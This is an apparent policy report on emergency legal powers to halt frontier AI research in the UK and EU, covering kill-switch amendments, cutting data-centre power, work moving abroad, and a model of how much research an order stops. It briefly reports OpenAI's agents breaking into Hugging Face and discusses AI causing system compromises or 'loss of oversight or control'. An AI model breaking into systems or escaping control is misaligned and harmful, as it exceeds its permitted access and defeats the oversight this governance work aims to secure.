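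The conditions are strict. A minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system caused or contributed to a compromise of at least one relevant network or information system, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include large-scale disruption to essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI system must also be available to "a substantial number of individuals" in the UK, or to those who run essential services.

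That last requirement would exclude most automated AI research. An unreleased model that a laboratory uses only for its own experiments is probably not available to a substantial number of people, even if a few hundred employees use it. Ministers could act only if the AI was already in fairly wide use and had helped to compromise a system. The text therefore doesn't support the claim by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, that the clause would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil.

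ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* also says that the clause defines superintelligence and could be the first law to do so. This overstates what the clause does, because the words the paper quotes come from a list of dangers that ministers would have to consider in a report every six months and have no effect on when the powers apply.

The most useful part of Sobel's clause would have been the preparations it required. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to ministers and hold regular exercises. The Civil Contingencies Act requires none of this, so officials using it might arrive at a data centre whose night staff had never practised shutting it down. Sobel's powers also had no 30-day limit. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, but would not have needed its approval. A company could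 have gone to the High Court if ministers had closed its premises or turned off its systems because it had broken the rules.

The clause would have had no effect on the office team. It mentions closing premises, but only to deal with a breach of the duties it would place on data centre operators.

The Commons passed the Bill on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and sent it to the Lords without Sobel's clause.

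### Lord Clement-Jones's kill switch and the government's reply

The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones tried again in early September, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. His amendment would have allowed the state to intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that some people outside Parliament supported the aim but argued that Britain also had to rely less on foreign technology.

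If an AI system in a British data centre threatened serious damage in the UK, ministers could already have it shut down under the Civil Contingencies Act. Clement-Jones's statement that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown" is therefore only partly true. Adding a specific kill-switch power could even make the Act a little harder to use. Emergency regulations have to be necessary, so ministers would need to explain why the specific power was too slow or not effective enough.

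Like Sobel's clause, his amendment would have done nothing about the office team, whose machines are abroad.

The government rejected the idea on 11 September, as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, adding that blocking access to models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a fair objection to using a kill switch against a foreign model, but not against a dangerous system in Britain, because turning that system off would at least stop that copy.

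Officials did say they were exploring more targeted measures, and some followed. On 12 October the government announced it would look at strengthening the Bill against risks from AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. The details are to follow in regulations, after consultation with industry.

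According to Miller, in *Cyber security*, the new clause lets ministers gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. It does not let them order anything to be switched off. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said that he might have to write to her. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but he is right that under this wording the government might never hear about a near miss.

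At the end of November the Bill was not yet law, and neither kill switch appeared to be in it. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to look at the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Cutting off the electricity

Whatever law a government uses, it may be tempted to stop a data centre by cutting its power. A large site usually has its own high-voltage connection, so the network company can often disconnect it without blacking out the neighbourhood.

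Ministers would need legal authority for this too. Section 96 of Britain's Electricity Act 1989 lets them give orders to electricity companies in a civil emergency, but it defines a civil emergency as one likely to disrupt electricity supplies. Dangerous AI research doesn't qualify unless it threatens those supplies. Otherwise, ministers would have to use the Civil Contingencies Act. In France, a prefect could try using the power to order any useful measure.

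Disconnecting the site from the grid wouldn't necessarily stop the machines. Most data centres have batteries that take over instantly and diesel generators that start within about a minute, often with fuel for a day or more. Officials would also have to shut down the generators, or stop fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out. Some AI training sites have less backup power, because a training run can restart from a saved copy.

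When OVHcloud's data centre in Strasbourg caught fire in March 2021, it took about three hours to cut off all the power, even though everyone there wanted it off. The building had no single switch for this. Cutting the power would presumably take longer if the operator objected.

The side effects depend on who else is in the building. A power cut at Bruyères-le-Châtel would mainly affect Mistral, possibly Nvidia, and any customers using the chips. Many other data centres house hundreds of companies, and a cloud region may run a bank's payments alongside a laboratory's experiments. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* argues that when a business shuts everything down to stop one agent, it also stops everything that shares the agent's infrastructure. The point is sound, although the author works for a software company that sells AI tools.

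The damage to hospitals could last much longer than the power cut. During the heatwave of July 2022, cooling failures shut down two data centres run by Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust. Doctors had to work on paper, and the trust needed weeks to recover all its systems. A government that deliberately caused similar disruption would struggle to defend it as proportionate, particularly under an Act meant to protect health services and supplies of money.

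It would be better to switch off only the laboratory's machines. In a building where each tenant has its own racks, the operator can cut the power to the laboratory's racks alone. In a public cloud, the laboratory's jobs may run across machines that other customers also use, so the provider would have to suspend the laboratory's account. Both methods are faster than waiting for the diesel to run out. They need the help of the operator or provider, which a legal order can require. Cutting the power to the whole site makes sense only if the operator refuses, or if officials fear that the AI has taken over the systems that control the machines.

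A power cut is almost useless against the office team, whose laptops have batteries and whose members have homes.

| Power | Trigger | Who carries it out | How long it lasts | Data centre | Office team without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation under Article 122 | serious economic difficulties | member states | as long as the Council decides | yes, after a week or more | possible, but hard to justify |
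| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | severe disruption of trade or supply chains | Commission and member states | up to 6 months, renewable | no | no |
| French prefect's order | urgent threat to public order or safety | prefect and police | until the threat ends | yes | doubtful |
| French defence requisition | threat to the population or to essential activities | French government | as long as the threat requires | yes | doubtful |
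| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | threat of serious damage in the UK | ministers, police and anyone they authorise | 30 days, renewable; 7 days from laying unless Parliament approves | yes | yes, if proportionate |
| Directions under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | national security risk from a regulated organisation's systems or suppliers | ministers and regulators | no fixed limit in the September wording on suppliers | only if its systems or suppliers cause the risk | no, in nearly all cases |
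| Sobel's and Clement-Jones's kill switches (apparently not in the Bill) | catastrophic risk from AI in wide use (Sobel); malfunction or misuse of a model (Clement-Jones) | ministers and data centre operators | no fixed limit in Sobel's text | yes, if the AI meets the conditions | no |
| Cutting off the electricity | depends on the law used | network company | until reconnection | yes, once the backup power stops | no |

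## Estimating what would move abroad after an order

If an order stops a project in London or Paris, the company can try to continue it elsewhere. Displacement is the part of the halted activity that resumes outside the territory the order covers. An order delays each part of a project until the order ends or a replacement is running abroad, whichever comes first. A 30-day order therefore delays a computing job by only an hour if the job restarts in Virginia an hour later, but it delays a team's work by the full 30 days if colleagues abroad would need six weeks to replace the team.

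The times in the table are rough judgements. They assume a company that already has offices and computing contracts abroad, as the large American laboratories do.

| Part of the project | Time to replace it abroad | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents and small experiments | minutes to hours | free chips, access rights |
| Copies of the weights | none if a copy is already abroad, otherwise hours | security rules |
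| A large training run | days to weeks | finding thousands of connected chips, contracts |
| Colleagues who take over | days to months | tacit knowledge, their own work |
| Staff who relocate | days to a year | visas, families, travel bans |
| Specialised hardware | months | export licences, suitable space |
| New buildings | one to three years or more | grid connections, construction |

### Jobs and weights

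Computing jobs move fastest, because cloud services already have ways to survive a breakdown. If a data centre goes down, software can send requests to another region and restart the model there, and tasks already in the queue may carry on, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*. This works the same way whether equipment fails or the police shut the site down. A job that runs in only one building does stop, so a training run, for example, has to restart elsewhere from its last saved copy.

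The weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, take up about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send them abroad in about half an hour. The saved copy of an unfinished training run is several times larger and might take a few hours. An order could forbid the transfer, but the American laboratories almost certainly keep copies of their weights in the United States already.

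The main limit on moving work abroad is the supply of available chips. The rest of the world has about 24 times as much AI computing power as the EU and the UK combined. If that grows 2.2-fold a year, the rest of the world adds as much computing power every three weeks or less as the EU and the UK have in total. But customers usually reserve new chips long before they arrive, so a company that suddenly needs some has to outbid another customer or take them from its other work. A large laboratory can reassign its own chips within days, as OpenAI did when it restricted its Astra experiments in August.

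Mistral would find it harder to move its work abroad because it has no parent company with chips there. Renting enough foreign chips for another large training run might take weeks, and the French government could forbid Mistral's managers to try.

### People

A colleague in California can take over a simple project, such as the one the London researcher runs with a dozen agents, in a day or two, because the instructions, code and results are on the company's systems. It takes much longer to replace a team that has spent two years deciding which training data to use, because its members know things they have never written down, such as which strange results to ignore. Agents may shorten the handover because they leave detailed records, but people still need time to read them.

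No office has 600 spare researchers to replace Google DeepMind's frontier staff in London, so the company would move only its highest-priority projects abroad.

Staff could also move abroad. EU citizens can generally live and work in Switzerland without a visa, so a French researcher at a Paris laboratory could be working in its Zurich office within days. British citizens lost that right with Brexit, and an American work visa usually takes weeks or months. Emergency regulations under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act could also ban travel. Few people would take their children out of school to move abroad because of a 30-day order, but many might if they expected the government to renew it for a year.

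### Chips and buildings

Companies would seldom need to move the chips unless an order lasted many months. A full rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so it can't go into an ordinary warehouse. Officials could also forbid its removal, and shipping it abroad may require permission from a third country. *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026), an investors' article that relies on law firms' summaries, reports that since November the United States has required licences for certain advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

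New buildings take the longest, mainly because of the electricity supply. Even Nscale's site in West Virginia, already under contract, is about a year from opening. A company facing a short emergency order would not start building, but one expecting a permanent ban might.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which used a great deal of computing power, and researchers at Cambridge University tracked what happened to the industry. Miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and whoever solves it first earns new bitcoins. The network's hash rate is the number of guesses all its machines make per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

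*Compute at Scale* (2023) estimates that China's mining industry used about 5 gigawatts at its peak, more than twice what all of Europe's AI data centres are likely to use at the end of this year.

China's government announced its ban on Bitcoin mining in May 2021 and cracked down in June. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on how decentralised networks like Bitcoin's are, gives the network's hash rate just before the fall as 197 EH/s. *Bitcoin mining* (2022), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives the low as 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, a fall of 71 per cent. By 21 December, just under six months later, the hash rate had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s.

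The Cambridge data also show where the machines appeared to be. The table gives the hash rate in EH/s for the last month before China reappeared in the data and for the following January. Some figures are calculated from the published shares.

| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 | Share in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 | 37.8% |
| China | about 0 | 39.6 | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 21.8 | 24.8 | 13.2% |
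| Canada | 11.5 | 12.2 | 6.5% |
| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 | 4.7% |
| World | 121 | 188 | 100% |

China's recorded share of the network jumped from zero to 22 per cent in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. They think many Chinese miners had never stopped, and had hidden their location in July and August by using internet connections in other countries. The data also placed 3 per cent of the network in Germany and 2 per cent in Ireland, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either country.

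The network's recovery therefore overstates how much mining moved abroad. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) put China's share at 46 per cent in April 2021, down from 75.5 per cent in September 2019, using data that covered only about 37 per cent of the network. At 46 per cent of 197 EH/s, China had about 91 EH/s, but if the whole fall in June came from China, its true figure was nearer 140 EH/s. Depending on which figure is right, between 28 and 44 per cent of China's former hash rate was back in China by January, or had never left.

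Illegal mining has also continued in China. Bitcoin News cites an industry estimate from Luxor that China had 14 per cent of the network's computing power in late 2025. With the network above 1,100 EH/s, that is about 155 EH/s, which is more than either estimate of China's total before the ban, though the machines are now much faster.

The mining that did leave China went where there were already sites and cheap power. Companies in Kazakhstan had mined on an industrial scale since 2017. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of machines crossing the border and these companies receiving many calls from owners who wanted to relocate. Other owners shipped their machines across the Pacific, mainly to the United States. Kazakhstan's hash rate peaked in October, then power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work.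 As with AI, electricity limited how much mining a new host country could take.

Bitcoin's design also draws in new miners when others shut down. The network pays out roughly the same number of new coins however many machines are running, so when Chinese miners switched off, everyone else earned more. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues that the hash rate should therefore recover after any ban that doesn't permanently lower bitcoin's price, although recovery could take longer if manufacturers haven't yet made enough new machines.

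AI research has no such mechanism. If a London team stops, a rival in California doesn't automatically earn more, although the team's own employer will want the work finished. A mining machine does the same job in Texas as in Sichuan without a research team, whereas a training method may depend on a few people who understand it. Mining machines can also run separately in sheds, while a large training run usually needs thousands of closely connected chips.

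These differences would make displacement slower for AI than for Bitcoin, but a laboratory with data centres in several countries can move its computing work without moving its chips, whereas miners who wanted to keep using their machines had to ship them. Six months is therefore a fair guess for moving hardware into existing buildings, but far too long for the large American laboratories, which already have most of their machines outside the EU and the UK.

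### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 order concerned AI directly, but it affected people using a model rather than those developing one. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately limit its use of personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, gave inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages. The order covered only people in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*), and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there.

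The two sides met by video on 5 April, and the Garante then set conditions for lifting the order. Its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. They included a privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and a request for users to confirm their age. None required OpenAI to stop developing models. ANSA (2023) reported that access returned on 28 April, after about four weeks.

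OpenAI's development work continued in the United States, where the order did not affect its researchers or their machines. Developers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. Some people probably also got around the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian searches for "VPN", a service that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and then fell back. Search data don't measure how many people used a VPN, or how many of them were developers.

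Italy's ban on ChatGPT had a small effect on programmers. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the daily activity of over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Experienced Italian developers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, but their overall output didn't change systematically. Less experienced ones were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because they were no longer correcting ChatGPT's mistakes. These results are weak evidence about the effects of a ban today, because agents now do far more of the programming work than ChatGPT did in 2023.

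The episode resembles an emergency order against an American laboratory in that the authority acted overnight against a company whose people and machines were nearly all out of reach. PPC Land (2026) notes that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. The company still obeyed within days, and it had a commercial reason to, since it wanted its Italian customers back. But it had to give up only one national market for a month, and it might have been less cooperative if it had been told to give up its next model.

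### Whether a partial halt is worth ordering

A government might want a halt even if it expected much of the work to resume abroad. A few days could be enough to question the researchers, contact the US government and find out whether the danger was real. Even a laboratory that resumed quickly would lose some time, and the delay might allow someone to notice a fault in a dangerous experiment before it ran.

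There is some evidence that regulators can delay AI training, but not that they can stop research altogether. In June 2024 Meta agreed with Ireland's data protection authority to pause its plans to train language models on public posts by adult users in the EU. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the pause lasted nearly a year and that Meta resumed with better ways for users to object and more protection for their data. Meta could still train on other data during the pause, so it did not have to stop building models.

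A halt can also preserve evidence if officials plan for it before the shutdown. Some records exist only in a machine's working memory and disappear when it shuts down, so an order should require the operator to save them first. If an office runs its experiments in America, the most important logs are probably on American servers. The staff may be the better source in that case, because officials can interview them in person.

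The last argument is that other countries may follow. After Italy acted, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations, and Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force. None of them had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, when a Rome court annulled Italy's later €15 million fine. A halt to frontier research would need the United States in particular to follow, because most of the machines are there.

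Opponents reply that a halt may push work to places with less oversight, and the Bitcoin ban is a good example. Some miners moved to Kazakhstan, which generates much of its electricity from coal, and the Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. Other miners stayed in China and hid, so officials knew less about mining than before. AI work could also become harder for officials to monitor. For instance, an American laboratory that cut off its EU staff from an unreleased model could also take that model outside the AI Act.

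How much a move abroad matters depends on where the work goes. Most of DeepMind's halted projects would probably go to California, where the company already trains and directs its models, so oversight of the whole programme would change little. The risk is greater with a long halt, because founders and investors would have time to choose a new country, and they might choose the one with the least oversight. This is a reason to prefer a halt of days or weeks with a definite purpose, such as testing a particular model, to an open-ended one.

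### ASML

ASML, in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so AI developers could not replace these machines by moving abroad. The machines use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on silicon wafers, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's AI chips, depends on them.

The Dutch government can stop ASML's deliveries without sending anyone abroad, because the machines need export licences. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts how it blocked the company's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019 under heavy American pressure. A worldwide stop would work like the American directive that took two Claude models offline in June.

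Servicing is a little harder to stop because ASML has engineers and spare parts near its customers' factories. A Dutch order could make the headquarters withhold parts, software updates and advice, but it could not directly restrain an engineer in Taiwan who already had the parts needed for a repair.

A ban on deliveries of chipmaking machines would slow growth in the supply of AI chips, but perhaps not for a year or more. Chipmakers need months to install and test a new machine, and a wafer then spends months in the factory before its chips go into servers and the servers into a data centre.

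A servicing ban would also affect machines that customers already have, but again not immediately. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that yields (the share of chips that work) at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance. The article gives no source for this estimate, which concerns older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It is only a rough guide to EUV machines, which are more complicated and might need attention sooner. Customers can also prepare by stockpiling, and two Chinese memory manufacturers already have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Critics of a servicing ban argue that Chinese engineers could take apart and copy the machines they have. Copying an EUV machine would be much harder.

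None of this would stop research under way, including a training run that ministers feared was about to finish, because chips already installed would keep running without anything more from ASML. The ban would also harm makers of phones, computers and other products that use advanced chips, long after the emergency had passed.

The Netherlands is resisting a much narrower ban. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, including an end to servicing. If they refused, the US government could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The Dutch government calls the bill's reach abroad unacceptable, and ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. China might also retaliate by limiting exports of critical raw materials.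 dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that Congress could pass the MATCH Act in December as part of the annual defence bill.

A worldwide stop would cost ASML far more, and it would also hurt American companies. Threatening one might bring the US government into talks about pausing AI research. The threat might also lead the government to use its own leverage over ASML, whose EUV machines contain light sources made in San Diego.

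## Calculating how much automated AI research an order would stop

An emergency order covering both the EU and the UK would stop about 3 per cent of the world's frontier AI research while it lasted, with a low case of 1 per cent and a high case of 9 per cent. Most of the effect would come from halting people's work rather than closing data centres, and more than half would come from Google DeepMind.

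These figures cover all research on frontier models, whether people or agents do it. A separate figure for automated research would be about the same, at least if other laboratories resemble Anthropic, where AI did large chunks of the work in more than 90 per cent of research tasks in August.

### One laboratory

An order can take away two things a laboratory needs: the people who direct its research and the chips that run it. The share of its research that it loses is

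**a·p·(1 − r) + (1 − a)·k·(1 − m)**

where

- a is the weight of human direction in the research, from 0 (agents need nobody) to 1 (people do everything);
- p is the share of the laboratory's research staff inside the territory;
- r is the part of their work that colleagues elsewhere take over;
- k is the share of its research compute inside the territory;
- m is the part of that computing work that it moves abroad.

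Suppose human direction counts for half of the research (a = 0.5), 30 per cent of the laboratory's staff are in the territory, and colleagues take on half of their work. The laboratory loses 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent, of its research because of the lost staff work. If 5 per cent of its research compute is also in the territory and it moves nine-tenths of that work abroad, it loses another 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.25 per cent. The total is 7.75 per cent. If this laboratory does a quarter of the world's frontier research, the world loses 1.9 per cent of that research.

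If agents improve until human direction counts for only a tenth (a = 0.1) and nothing else changes, the loss through people falls to 1.5 per cent and the loss through compute rises to 0.45 per cent. The total is 1.95 per cent of the laboratory's research, or 0.5 per cent of the world's. More automation therefore cuts the order's effect by three-quarters and raises compute's share of that effect from 3 to 23 per cent.

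The laboratory in this example resembles DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that a coming union vote covers 1,200 employees in London, and Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives a worldwide total of 4,013. London therefore has 30 per cent of the staff, and the example assumes that it has the same share of the researchers. The share would be 50 per cent with the older figure of 2,000 UK staff, and 17 per cent with the worldwide total of 7,000 from TrueUp, a weaker source.

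### How much human direction counts

Nobody has measured a, but figures from OpenAI and Anthropic give a rough idea of it. People did about 24 per cent of the work at OpenAI in August, measured by hours. At Anthropic, 74 per cent of the work was still below AL4, the level at which a person only supervises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it, which makes the 74 per cent more meaningful than a simple count of tasks. The midpoint of the two figures is 49 per cent, close to the 0.5 in the example.

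Economists would look at spending instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1 per cent more of that input. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so a would be about 0.33. That estimate dates from 2024, before agents did much of the work. OpenAI said this July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so a has probably fallen since 2024.

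### The assumptions for each laboratory

The first step in a world estimate is to decide each laboratory's share of the world's research. Compute is the best available guide. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 DeepMind used 1.58 million of the 6.13 million H100-equivalents at the five largest American developers (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI), or 26 per cent. These totals include chips that serve customers, so they overstate the research share of laboratories with popular products.

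The five also don't do all of the world's frontier research. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the data cover only the largest American developers so far, partly because its researchers know that industry best. The estimate here assumes that the five do 80 per cent of the world's frontier research, with DeepMind doing 21 per cent and the other four 59 per cent. Mistral's two known deployments have about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the five, so it is assigned 1 per cent of the world's research. The remaining 19 per cent belongs to Chinese laboratories, Microsoft and smaller companies, and the estimate treats it all as out of reach. Some of it is within reach, but if Microsoft and the start-ups did 2 per cent of the world's research with a third of their staff in the territory, including them would add less than 0.2 percentage points.

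If DeepMind's 600 frontier researchers in the UK are 30 per cent of its total, it has 2,000 worldwide. If the other four American companies had as many researchers per chip as DeepMind, they would have about 5,700 between them. The counts of UK and EU teams then give the remaining values of p.

For chips, we assume that the EU and the UK together hold 4 per cent of each American laboratory's research compute, with a range of 2 to 6, because that is their share of the world's AI compute. This is probably too high, since no European site is publicly known to have helped train the laboratories' leading models. We divide the share between the UK and the EU in proportion to their cloud regions with GPUs, of which the UK has 2 and the EU has 9. In the high case, the EU alone has 5 per cent. CFG's *Special Compute Zones* gives the same figure, based on older data from Epoch AI.

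The values of r and m are judgements for an order of about 30 days, based on the estimates of how fast work can move abroad. An r of 0.5 is a compromise, because the evidence is mixed. According to Fortune (2026), only a relatively small group of people has the experience to train and improve frontier models, which would make DeepMind's London staff hard to replace. But some of the most important have already left. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads a key AI coding effort at Google, moved from Britain to California this year.

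A high m is easier to defend. Four per cent of the five laboratories' compute is about 245,000 H100-equivalents. The laboratories could rent that much elsewhere, though the market is tight. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent this year. The laboratories could also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could replace 4 per cent of its research chips by taking 4 per cent of the chips that serve customers.

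| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, DeepMind in the UK | 17% | 30% | 50% | staff totals above |
| p, DeepMind in the EU | 2% | 3.5% | 6% | count of EU teams |
| p, other four American laboratories in the UK | 1.1% | 2.2% | 6.1% | count of UK teams, with the allowance for Meta |
| p, other four American laboratories in the EU | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | count of EU teams |
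| r, American laboratories | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | judgement |
| k, American laboratories in the UK | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% | measurement of computing power |
| k, American laboratories in the EU | 1.6% | 3.3% | 5% | measurement of computing power |
| m, American laboratories | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | judgement |
| r and m, Mistral | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | judgement |

Every case assumes that Mistral has 75 per cent of its staff and all of its research compute in the EU. The weight of human direction stays at 0.5, because changing it would raise one part of the loss and lower the other. The calculation also assumes that the order is lawful and that everyone in the territory obeys it.

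### Three orders in three territories

The first order closes data centres, the second stops research staff from working and makes them cancel their agents, and the third does both. The table shows the share of the world's frontier research each order would stop, after allowing for work that resumes elsewhere.

| Territory | Order | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | data centres only | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
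| | research staff only | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| | both | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| EU | data centres only | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| | research staff only | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| | both | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| EU and UK | data centres only | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| | research staff only | 0.7% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| | both | 0.9% | 3.1% | 8.8% |

Closing data centres in the UK would stop almost no research in the central case, because the leading laboratories have few of their chips there and could move the work elsewhere. Stopping the work of research staff in the UK would halt more of the world's research than closing every data centre and stopping every research team in the EU.

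Nearly two-thirds of the EU's central figure comes from Mistral, whose models are well behind the frontier. If Mistral is left out, an EU order would stop 0.4 per cent of the world's research, and a joint order 2.4 per cent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the central case for the joint order, which starts at 3.1 per cent.

| Assumption changed | Values tried | World research stopped |
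|---|---|---|
| r, American laboratories | 0.8 to 0.2 | 1.8% to 4.5% |
| a | 0.24 to 0.74 | 2.1% to 4.1% |
| p, DeepMind in the UK | 17% to 50% | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| DeepMind's share of world research | 14.5% to 28.7% | 2.7% to 3.7% |
| m, American laboratories | 0.95 to 0.5 | 3.1% to 3.8% |
| k, American laboratories | 2% to 6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |

The values for DeepMind's share of world research come from Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for DeepMind's compute, 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That interval is very wide, but the estimate depends more on how well colleagues abroad could replace the European teams. Better data on the laboratories' chips in Europe would hardly change today's estimate, but could matter more once agents need less direction.

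### More automation and more European chips

By 2031, agents may need much less direction, and Europe may have a larger share of the world's chips. With Norway removed from the European total, the EU and the UK would have 5.1 per cent of the world's AI compute in Europe 2031's default forecast and 13.7 per cent in its ambitious scenario. This assumes that Norway's share of the European total is the same in both. The table combines these figures with a = 0.1, keeps today's split between the UK and the EU, and covers an order that halts both people and machines.

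| Scenario | UK | EU | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, a = 0.5 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Today's compute share, a = 0.1 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 2031 default share, a = 0.1 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 2031 ambitious share, a = 0.1 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 2031 ambitious share, a = 0.1, only half of the computing work moves abroad | 1.3% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

Automation cuts the UK figure from 1.9 to 0.4 per cent, since almost all of the British order's reach is through people. The EU figure changes little because the European order gains about as much reach through machines, mostly Mistral's, as it loses through people.

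More chips in Europe would add little to the amount of research an order stopped if companies could still move nine-tenths of their work elsewhere. They would be less likely to manage that if Europe had a larger share of the world's chips. In the ambitious scenario, the rest of the world would have about six times as much AI compute as the EU and the UK, down from 24 times today. Replacing a seventh of the world's chips in a few days would be very difficult, so the last row may be more realistic than the one above it.

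The table holds each company's share of research and staff constant for five years, though these shares will probably change. FutureSearch expects DeepMind's UK headcount to be about 9 per cent higher in 2027 than in 2025, with a 25 to 30 per cent chance that it will be lower. If DeepMind grows faster elsewhere, the UK's share of its staff will fall and a British order will reach less of the company.

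### The world, the territory and the leading laboratory

The effect of an order can be measured as the share of the world's research it would stop, the share of the research in the territory it would stop, or the time the leading laboratory would lose. The results differ greatly for the same order.

The 3.1 per cent is a share of the world's research. Setting r and m to zero gives the share located in the EU and the UK, which is 6.9 per cent. A joint order on staff and data centres would stop all of that research on the first day if everyone obeyed. A minister could then truthfully announce that frontier AI research in the territory had stopped, even though just over half of it had resumed elsewhere or soon would. An order on staff alone would stop 69 per cent of the research in the territory, and an order on data centres alone would stop 31 per cent.

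The delay to one laboratory is roughly the share of research it loses multiplied by the length of the order. Under a 30-day joint order, DeepMind would lose 8.6 per cent of its research, a delay of about two and a half days. OpenAI and Anthropic would each lose about 1 per cent, a delay of about seven hours. All three have models within two points of each other on Artificial Analysis' index, so any of them could release the next leading model. The order could delay the frontier by about two and a half days if DeepMind would have released that model, or about seven hours if OpenAI or Anthropic would have.

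The delay may be shorter than two and a half days, because in Tadepalli's model researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, so losing some of them slows progress less than proportionally. He doesn't give a separate value for this effect, but if progress rose only with the square root of research effort, DeepMind's delay would be 1.3 days. But if the London team had to finish one component before a large training run could start, the run could be late by the full 30 days.

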